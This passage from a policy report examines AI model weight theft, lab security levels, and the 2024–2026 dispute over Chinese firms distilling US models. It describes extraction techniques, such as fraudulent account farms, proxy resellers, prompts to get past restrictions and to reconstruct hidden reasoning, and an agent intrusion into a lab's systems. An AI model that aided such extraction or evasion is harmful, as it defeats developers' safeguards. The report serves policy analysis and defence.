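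There are also reasons to think that few or no thefts have taken place. Weight files are large enough to attract notice, and Chinese companies have less risky options, such as downloading capable free models or training their own on the outputs of a rival's model. Those options are less useful to an agency that wants the newest model for its own use.

### RAND's five levels of security

The strength of the laboratories' defences is a better guide to what a state could do than the record of past thefts. The 2024 RAND study provides the usual scale for measuring those defences. The scale grades attacks by the people, time and money behind them, and matches each grade with a level of security that would probably stop it.

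| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
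| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The same government can appear in more than one row. A state that sends deceptive emails to many companies at once is far easier to stop than one that spends years targeting a single laboratory, perhaps with a recruited employee inside. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* was pessimistic about stopping the second kind of attack. *Certified Safe* (2024) summarises it as finding that existing practice was insufficient and that even large investments might not keep out the best-resourced states.

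The estimates in the table date from 2024, and AI systems can now do part of an attacker's work. An operation that then took ten professionals several months may now need fewer people and less time, so a laboratory that has not improved its defences may now rank lower on the scale.

RAND's advice included keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them. Gekker and colleagues rank insiders among the most significant risks. They report that states are trying to recruit employees and to place people inside American AI companies through deceptive applications for remote jobs. As remedies, they discuss extending government security clearances to researchers in sensitive roles and checking applicants for ties to foreign intelligence without granting a clearance. Screening applicants might not have stopped Ding, who had worked at Google for three years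 before he began copying files. Restricting permissions and monitoring the logs more closely would have been more likely to stop him.

### What the laboratories can stop now

Anthropic has been unusually specific about which thieves it expects to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the security standard the company set for its more dangerous models. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists and the company's own employees, but it covers state-sponsored hackers only if they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". This is close to RAND's third security level. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to protect against theft by states. The evaluation criticised the company for being vague about the resources it would devote to protection and called for a measurable threshold.

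The security reviews reported by the *Financial Times* in 2026 reached similar conclusions about Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders can rarely test such claims themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous third-party assessments of the leading companies' safety and security practices, which would at least let governments and customers compare the companies on the same terms.

Two incidents in October 2026 show how incomplete outsiders' view of AI laboratories' security is. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but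 said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking Anthropic's rules for outside testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its models worked. Internal messages could still help a thief by showing who has access to the weights and which employees are unhappy or short of money, and they may contain research ideas worth stealing. These intruders announced themselves, but Anthropic might have discovered a breach by a hostile intelligence service much later or never.

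On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, as TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. A microphone could not have copied them, but a recording could capture training methods, release plans or the names of people with access. There is no public evidence that the engineer was working for a foreign government.

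In both cases, the public has only the company's word that the weights were safe. That is no reason to disbelieve either company, but a finding of "no sign" of access depends on the quality of the logs and the skill of the people who read them. Google, for example, had found no sign of Ding's main uploads until late December 2023.

### The European duty to protect models

The European Union has made protection against theft a legal obligation. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate others. American companies that offer such models in Europe must comply. The duty took effect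 in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, asks each company to state which attackers its defences should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects. A company that expects an attack by a foreign intelligence service therefore has to plan for one, but the code does not require every company to meet RAND's fourth or fifth security level.

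Signatories also promise to report a serious cyber security breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of becoming aware of it. This could give governments evidence that companies might prefer to keep private. But the reports need not become public, and they go to the EU even though the victim may be an American company. A company also can't report a theft it hasn't detected.

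### Detection and the force of a norm

A government cannot protest, impose sanctions or expel anyone over a theft that nobody has noticed. For a state deciding whether to steal a model, the expected cost is the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. That chance is itself a product. Suppose that the victim has an even chance of noticing the theft and, having noticed it, an even chance of tracing it convincingly to the right state. If the victim's government then has a 40 per cent chance of acting, the overall chance of a penalty is

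0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

To make a $1 billion theft a bad bet, the penalty would have to cost the thief more than $10 billion, or just over $5 billion if the victim were sure to notice. Better monitoring at a laboratory therefore strengthens a norm as a harsher threat does, and a government can encourage such monitoring without anyone else's agreement.

Because theft is hard to detect, a promise not to steal weights is also hard to trust. A state that keeps its promise cannot prove that it has not copied a rival's weights, and the rival cannot tell whether the state is complying or stealing undetected. FireEye could count Chinese intrusions before and after the 2015 pledge because its customers suffered so many of them. A state might need to steal a leading model's weights only once or twice a year, too seldom for any trend to appear. The two sides would have to judge compliance from single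 incidents, and each would probably suspect the worst.

Stronger defences would also help to identify the thief. If a laboratory could reliably stop criminals and its own employees, as RAND's third level requires, a successful theft would point towards a state. The victim would still need evidence from logs, intelligence or the later use of the model to establish which state was responsible and why. Companies would have to keep those logs for years, because a government may first learn of a theft long afterwards, from a defector or a captured server. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) treats the theft of a powerful model by a foreign state as an emergency for which the federal government should prepare. That preparation depends on companies telling the government promptly when they suspect a theft, even before they can identify the thief.

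## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation dispute of 2024 to 2026

Distillation, training one model on another's answers, lets a company reproduce much of what a rival's model can do without obtaining its weights. American AI companies and security agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, and the US State Department calls it stealing. The Chinese government calls distillation an ordinary technique that American companies use too. The 2015 pledge forbids governments to conduct or knowingly support theft, so it covers distillation only if distillation is theft and a government was knowingly involved.

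### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers formally introduced distillation in 2015, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). A large "teacher" model trains a smaller "student", which then does similar work at lower cost. Companies routinely do this with their own models. A company that owns both models can train the student on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word, while an outside customer normally sees only the finished text.

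The developer first chooses questions that exercise the skill it wants, such as fixing faults in software, and sends them to the teacher. It then throws out poor answers, for instance by running the code or by having another model grade the text. Finally it trains the student on what remains. At each point in the teacher's answer, the student estimates the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average of

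loss = −ln(probability the student gave to the teacher's actual next token).

The loss is 2.3 if the student gave that token a 10 per cent chance and 0.1 if it gave 90 per cent. After thousands of examples, the student tends to answer new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters reported the case in an investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

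A teacher model can also help without supplying answers to copy. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had Claude mark answers against a scoring guide. The marks could then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever scores well. Other distillers had Claude invent tens of thousands of tasks for a student model to practise on. Distillers also want the teacher's reasoning, the working it writes before answering, which laboratories often hide. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek worked around this by showing Claude a finished response and asking it to write out the reasoning that might have led there.

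The student picks up skills only in the areas the questions covered. It does not receive the teacher's weights, architecture or training data, and its developer still needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on. The White House concedes that the copies fall short of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic adds that a student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, which is plausible because a distiller who wants useful answers has no reason to keep the refusals.

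Distillation is also harder to prove than the theft of a weight file, because a distilled model has its own weights, whereas a stolen copy matches the original number for number. Even a close resemblance in style proves little, since the web contains so much text written by ChatGPT that any developer who collects web pages will pick some up. The evidence has to come mainly from the accuser's own records of access to the original model.

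### What the laboratories disclosed

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). It set them out in a memo to a US House of Representatives committee on 12 February 2026. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", services that hide where a request comes from (Seetharaman and Arámburo). The employees had also written code to collect answers automatically, according to Just Security. Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model (Uren, 2026, in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*).

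Anthropic gave the fullest account, on 23 February. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of holding another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. The September figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). They cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives daily averages.

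| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 | Daily average, September figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
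| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – | – |

Anthropic said it had traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running, and saw it move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

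The counts are also only a rough measure of how much training material the companies obtained. Programmers at Chinese AI companies use Claude to write software, and the US agencies themselves say that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for internal development, so some of the exchanges may have had nothing to do with training. The counts may also miss some exchanges, because Anthropic could count only those it detected.

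Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese users depend on a grey market. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes how suppliers in this market register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers and forge identity documents. If a forgery fails, they recruit people in poor countries to pass the identity check in person. Proxy services known as "transfer stations" then pass customers' requests to Claude, at prices as much as 70 to 90 per cent below the official ones. The customers include students, professors and hobbyists.

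Some of these services also sell records of their customers' questions and Claude's answers to companies that train models. A Chinese laboratory can therefore distil Claude without sending it any requests, by training on answers to other people's questions. Anthropic would see only the proxy in its logs. The laboratory has not broken any agreement with Anthropic, because it never made one, and a government official would have trouble tracing where the data came from.

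### The White House memo and the joint advisory

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. He wrote in a memo that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions. He also accepted that distillation has legitimate uses. The memo was a policy statement with no binding force, as The Next Web notes. The State Department sent a formal protest to Beijing and told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander", Uren reports.

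The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September is more specific, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It lists American models that each supposedly distilled but offers no evidence for the lists. The agencies describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, switching routes automatically when a provider blocks one, and checking whether the provider has tampered with its answers. These checks make sense, because the agencies also advise American companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. The agencies contend that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development work.

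The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek distilled cannot be right as it stands. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7, which is on the list, came out in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, all too late to have been used to train either one. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the mid-2025 end date the agencies give.

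The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, so Moonshot needed no false account to learn from it. A more serious charge is that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lends this charge some support, since it mentions one distillation case involving Anthropic's most advanced class of models.

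These errors do not mean the campaigns were invented, since OpenAI and Anthropic had already described DeepSeek's from their own records. But the errors matter if the United States wants other governments to act on its claims, because a country deciding whether to join a protest would reasonably ask how carefully the agencies had checked the rest of those claims.

### How far the Chinese government is involved

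The agencies say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The G20 norm prohibits countries from conducting or supporting theft, so awareness alone would not breach it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as tacitly encouraged but not directed by China's leaders.

For an investigation published in November 2026, Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the material. Officials encourage it as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to deploy in manufacturing, but the government documents do not instruct companies to distil American models.

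A factory can follow that policy legally by distilling Alibaba's Qwen, whose weights are free to download. To show state support for theft, an accuser would need evidence, perhaps from a grant application, that officials backed a particular project knowing that it relied on false accounts or forbidden uses of an American model. Chinese researchers have been open about which models they distill. Alibaba staff wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to make training material for smaller Qwen models, apparently without considering this an admission of wrongdoing.

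The norm's commercial-intent clause is easy to satisfy here, because the accused companies sell access to their models or use them to attract business. As in the chip cases, it is harder to connect the commercial act to a government.

### China's reply

China's commerce ministry answered the advisory the next day. It called distillation a "neutral technical means" that companies everywhere use, including American ones, and said the accusations had no legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry also said Chinese companies publish models for the world to use and some American companies have disclosed distilling them. It accused Washington of trying to preserve a monopoly in computing power and data. It said China would take countermeasures if the United States acted against its companies, but was willing to discuss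 the subject as an equal.

Much of this is true. Anthropic and the US agencies both call distillation legitimate in itself. Western researchers have also trained models on a rival's answers. The Fudan essay cites Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, which both learned from the output of OpenAI's models, though Stanford limited Alpaca to non-commercial research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade competing products. The essay's other American example, Composer 2, is weaker because the coding company Cursor built it by further training the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is not distillation.

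The charge of double standards is strongest on the laboratories' own training data, because a company that defends using other people's work without permission as learning is badly placed to call it theft when a competitor learns from its model. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading about seven million pirated books, and in September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. OpenAI and others still face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers whose work they used without asking.

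The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* adds that the advisory contains no evidence (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That is a fair complaint about the advisory, though the laboratories had described some of their attribution methods.

The ministry did not address the deception. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the foreign ministry, in a separate reply, did not dispute the claims about hidden routes or shared subscriptions, and that none of the accused companies had publicly rebutted the details. It did not address the impossible dates either. The comparison with American use of Chinese models also leaves out consent, since Moonshot invites the world to download Kimi, while Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude and does not offer it in China.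 A defender of the Chinese companies could answer that a seller who shuts out a whole country leaves users there no honest way to get access, but the ministry did not make that argument.

### Whether distillation is illegal

No law forbids distillation as such, and the Fudan essay notes that there is no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes intellectual property. Whether it does depends on which part of the conduct a court examines.

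Breach of contract is the simplest claim. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. But breach of contract is a private wrong, usually remedied by damages or closing the account. The laboratory also has to find a defendant who agreed to the terms, and in the grey market that may be a reseller using someone else's passport. Enforcing an American judgment in China would be even harder.

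Trade-secret law matters more because the 2015 pledge names trade secrets. A copier can argue that a model's answers are not secret, since the company sells them to anyone who pays. US trade-secret law also allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions. But the same statute lists misrepresentation among the improper ways to acquire a secret, and using a false identity is misrepresentation. Hidden reasoning is easier to protect than ordinary answers because the laboratory has taken steps to keep it from customers.

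The laboratories can draw some support from *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an American case about insurance quotes. A company had used a bot to copy millions of quotes from a competitor's public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court held that taking them in bulk could still amount to misappropriating the database behind them. A laboratory could make the same argument about millions of answers and the model that produced them. The analogy is imperfect because the copied quotes reproduced part of the database, whereas a student model doesn't reproduce any of the teacher's weights.

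Copyright law gives AI laboratories little protection against distillation. US law protects only works with a human author, which excludes most of what a model writes by itself, and OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights exist in the answers they receive. Laboratories that sued for copyright infringement would also undermine the fair use defence they rely on for their own training. In a case brought by authors against Anthropic, the judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but he allowed the claims over pirated copies to proceed. Under the same reasoning, training on another model's answers could be fair use, and the dispute would be over how the company obtained them.

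The Chinese companies are most exposed legally over how they gained access to the models. Lying to obtain a paid service can be fraud, and returning under a new name after a ban may count as unauthorised access to a computer. A customer who only breaks a rule about the purpose of use probably does not commit the latter offence, because the US Supreme Court read the main anti-hacking statute narrowly in 2021. China's unfair-competition law, as revised in 2025, also forbids a business to obtain another's data by fraud or by getting round technical protections. It is doubtful that a Chinese court would apply this law for an American company that refuses to serve China, but because the law exists, the claim that the accusations have no legal basis is too sweeping.

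The WTO's rules on trade secrets support the same conclusion. The footnote to Article 39 of the TRIPS agreement counts breach of contract as a dishonest commercial practice, although the article applies only if the information is secret. The United States would therefore have a stronger case if it complained about false accounts and the extraction of hidden reasoning without using the word "distillation". When American officials raised the subject in Chengdu in July 2026, they said only that some of the activity could amount to theft.

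### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions on the distillers, acknowledges that the public record does not show how much any particular laboratory relies on distillation. The companies making the accusation also have a stake in the dispute. Anthropic cites distillation as a reason for tighter controls on chip exports, arguing that the practice makes Chinese developers look more inventive than they are.

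The volume of data alone doesn't show how much a model gained from distillation, because developers mostly use another model's answers late in training. By then the model has already learned a great deal, and a small set of good examples can train it to work in a new way. The Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 examples were enough to be useful. If each exchange yields 2,000 tokens and a leading model trains on ten trillion, the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's first disclosure about DeepSeek would come to 300 million tokens, or 0.003 per cent of the total. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 3 per cent.

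Distillation cannot supply the rest of the model, such as its architecture, because a company does not learn those designs from a rival's answers. The Fudan essay points to Chinese work on architecture, including DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention, which reduces the cost of running a model on long texts. Although the essay scorns the American case, it expects curbs on distillation to raise costs late in training and leave a shortage of high-quality synthetic data. Chinese companies would probably not feel such a shortage if they got little from American models.

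American laboratories have tightened their defences against distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, says that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. The company also restricted access to Claude's reasoning, and it says that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens (Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026)). These are early results from one company, and distillers may find new routes or turn to other models. If the results hold, laboratories can stop much of the copying without any agreement from Beijing.

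The first sign of an effect on a Chinese company came in November, when Z.AI missed the planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributes the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This supports the American view, but it rests on a single anonymous source, described as a person familiar with the matter. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built that model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

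A new US rule threatens Moonshot's access to computing power abroad. If it loses that access, the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Uren reports that chip problems had already delayed DeepSeek's V4 model, because the company first tried to train it on Huawei's processors and failed.

On this evidence, distillation probably helped Chinese companies gain particular skills, especially in coding and the use of software tools, sooner and more cheaply than they could have alone. It has not been shown to be the main reason they caught up. The coming releases may not settle the question, because the chip rule took effect on 19 November, weeks after Anthropic announced its results, and a delay in a Chinese model could now result from either the chip rule or reduced distillation.

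## Indictments, sanctions and export controls in place of agreement

The United States and its allies have several ways to punish the theft of AI models and chip secrets without China's consent. None requires proof that a state broke the G20 norm, and some apply to thefts that the norm permits.

| Instrument | Who decides | What they must show | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Espionage Act (1996) | US prosecutors, then a jury or judge | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including intent to benefit a foreign state or knowledge that the theft would | Rare next to ordinary trade-secret charges |
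| Cyber sanctions order (2015) | US Treasury, with the Justice and State Departments | Hacking from abroad that significantly threatens the country and, for stolen secrets, a commercial or financial motive | From December 2016, mostly for other kinds of hacking |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (signed in 2023) | The president, through the State Department | Knowing involvement in, or benefit from, a significant theft of trade secrets that threatens the country | February and October 2026 |
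| Entity List | A committee of US departments | Reasonable cause to believe that an organisation threatens US security or foreign policy | Hundreds of Chinese organisations |
| EU cyber sanctions (2019) | All member governments, unanimously | A cyber attack with a significant effect | 17 people and four organisations by January 2025 |
| Joint public attribution | Each government for itself | No agreed standard | Several times against China, notably in 2018 and 2021 |

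### Prosecution

An individual convicted of economic espionage faces up to 15 years in prison, compared with 10 for ordinary theft of trade secrets. A senior national security official in the Justice Department must approve the charge. The charge is hard to prove, as Jinhua's acquittal and the loss of Ding's espionage convictions showed.

Prosecutors have succeeded against one Chinese intelligence officer, Yanjun Xu. According to *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for a think tank allied with President Trump, Xu ran a campaign from about 2013 to 2018 to steal aviation secrets from the United States and France. He recruited people inside aviation companies and coordinated attempts to hack the companies. He could be arrested only because he travelled to Belgium to meet an engineer who was by then cooperating with the FBI. A jury convicted him in 2021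 and a judge sentenced him to 20 years, but the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange in November 2024.

Most officers never take that risk, and the five the United States charged in 2014 have not stood trial. An indictment still limits where its targets can travel and puts detailed evidence on the public record, which other governments can use when deciding whether to support an accusation.

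### Two kinds of sanctions

The 2015 cyber sanctions order is the American penalty closest in wording to the pledge. It covers hackers who steal trade secrets "for commercial or competitive advantage" and foreign companies that knowingly use the stolen secrets. It could therefore apply to a chip maker that built a factory around a manufacturing recipe it knew hackers had stolen, even if nobody could identify the hackers. Americans may not do business with anyone the Treasury lists under the order.

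The Treasury has seldom used the order in this way. The first targets under it, in December 2016, were Russian intelligence agencies that had interfered in the American election. In 2018 the Treasury sanctioned an Iranian institute that had stolen research from hundreds of universities. The Chinese companies it sanctioned in January 2025 had helped hackers break into critical infrastructure and telephone networks, and the pledge does not cover such intrusions.

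The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act has a broader reach because it does not require hacking, a commercial motive or a link to a government. The president must identify foreign persons who knowingly took part in a significant theft of American trade secrets, benefited from it or gave it significant support, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. According to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the American AI policy institute IAPS, the president must then impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on each company and freeze the assets of each individual.

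The government first used the act on 24 February 2026, more than three years after it became law. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) says that Peter Williams, an Australian working for an American defence contractor, stole eight "zero-day exploits", methods of attacking software through flaws that have no fix yet. Operation Zero, a Russian broker that sells such exploits to customers including the Russian government, acquired them. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the State Department sanctioned the company, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. The Treasury sanctioned them and four others the same day under the cyber sanctions order.

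The case resembles a possible theft of model weights more than most hacking cases do. An insider took a few digital files, and anyone who obtained them could use them immediately. The State Department did not have to decide whether the Russian government wanted the files for espionage or for business. The department applied the same test in October to Ding's company and four other Chinese companies.

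Distillation is a harder case under the act, because the government would have to argue that a model's answers, taken in bulk, are a trade secret. IAPS thinks they may qualify but calls this a novel interpretation. If the argument succeeded, the act's clause on significant support could also cover the proxy services that sell access to Claude in China.

### The Entity List

An Entity List decision is quicker than a trial and needs less evidence. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add an organisation to the list by majority vote. They need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it is involved in activities against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Suppliers must then obtain a licence to send it American technology, and Commerce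 normally refuses it.

Removing an organisation from the US Entity List takes a unanimous vote, and Jinhua stayed on the list even after its acquittal. Companies have little reason to change their behaviour if they expect to remain listed regardless.

Listed companies can also evade the restrictions. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites research by the risk intelligence company Kharon, which found Chinese companies setting up new, unlisted subsidiaries within weeks. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began applying the restrictions automatically to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, but it suspended this rule until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

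### Joint accusations and how sure governments must be

In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese hackers with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security. Their group had broken into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach the customers. Governments including Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand backed the accusation. Britain also said the hacking broke the promises on trade secrets that China had made to Britain and the G20 in 2015, one of the few times a government has openly accused another of breaking the norm.

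The European Union sanctioned people and a company over the same campaign, but not until July 2020. Its cyber sanctions freeze assets and ban travel. Every member government must agree to them, so one country with valuable trade links to China can block them. When governments judge whether an attack was serious enough to sanction, they may consider what commercially sensitive data the hackers reached and what they gained. Anyone sanctioned can challenge the evidence in the EU's courts.

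Allies do not always make the same accusation. In July 2021 the United States and Britain blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for breaking into Microsoft's email servers around the world. The EU said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory and urged China to act against it. A victim that needs its allies to join in penalties may have to settle for a statement weak enough for all of them to sign.

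No treaty sets a standard of proof for public accusations. In their 2015 report, UN experts asked governments to substantiate them but did not say how. Under the general law of state responsibility, private hackers' conduct counts as a state's own if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A state's knowledge of what the hackers are doing is not enough to meet that test.

The September 2026 advisory on distillation alleges only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the practice. American intelligence agencies use "likely" to mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent.

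### The bills of 2026

Four bills before Congress deal with distillation. The furthest along is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which two Republicans introduced in April. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved an amended version 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines the offence of a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model. The person must also get round access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms of service that forbid training on the model's answers. Officials may infer the purpose from the number and pattern of the questions, the use of several accounts together,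 or a match between the questions and another model's development schedule.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department would have to produce an assessment identifying the companies responsible, the services that sell them accounts, and any government agencies that had given the companies "material assistance". It would then publish the attackers' names, and the president could choose to freeze their assets. The finding on government assistance would matter most for the G20 norm, because it would address whether the Chinese government had supported the companies.

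As originally worded, the bill would require the committee that manages the Entity List to vote on adding offenders, but only for conduct after the first assessment. The mandatory vote might therefore not cover anything Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, although the committee could still list the accused companies under its existing powers.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that running the bill's programme would take the equivalent of five full-time staff and cost $35 million by 2031. The office expects the penalties to affect very few additional people and companies.

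A similar Senate bill, the BLADE Act, was introduced on 5 August by two Republicans and two Democrats. The Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) says the bill would have the government expose foreign distillers and authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them. The Senate sent the bill to the Banking Committee, whose chairman is one of its sponsors.

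The other two bills focus on defence. One, announced in July, would help AI companies work together against espionage and distillation (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). The other, from October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

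None of the four bills appears to have become law. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress in mid-November to pass H.R. 8283. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What has happened to the six companies

Existing law allows the government to list or sanction the six companies that the agencies named in September. The government does not appear to have done so over distillation. Z.AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025, but it was listed for helping to modernise China's military.

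*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel had apparently found enough evidence to list the companies, so the obstacle was diplomatic. Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that good relations between the two governments protect them better than complying with an American company's terms of service.

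On 23 November the US Commerce Department blacklisted Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, citing a significant risk that Apex, Megaspeed and five other organisations would help divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*, reports that Apex paid Megaspeed up to $474 million in advance. Customs records show that the company began importing Nvidia chips within a week. Alibaba says that Apex has never helped divert chips and plans to challenge the listing.

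### The November rule on overseas data centres

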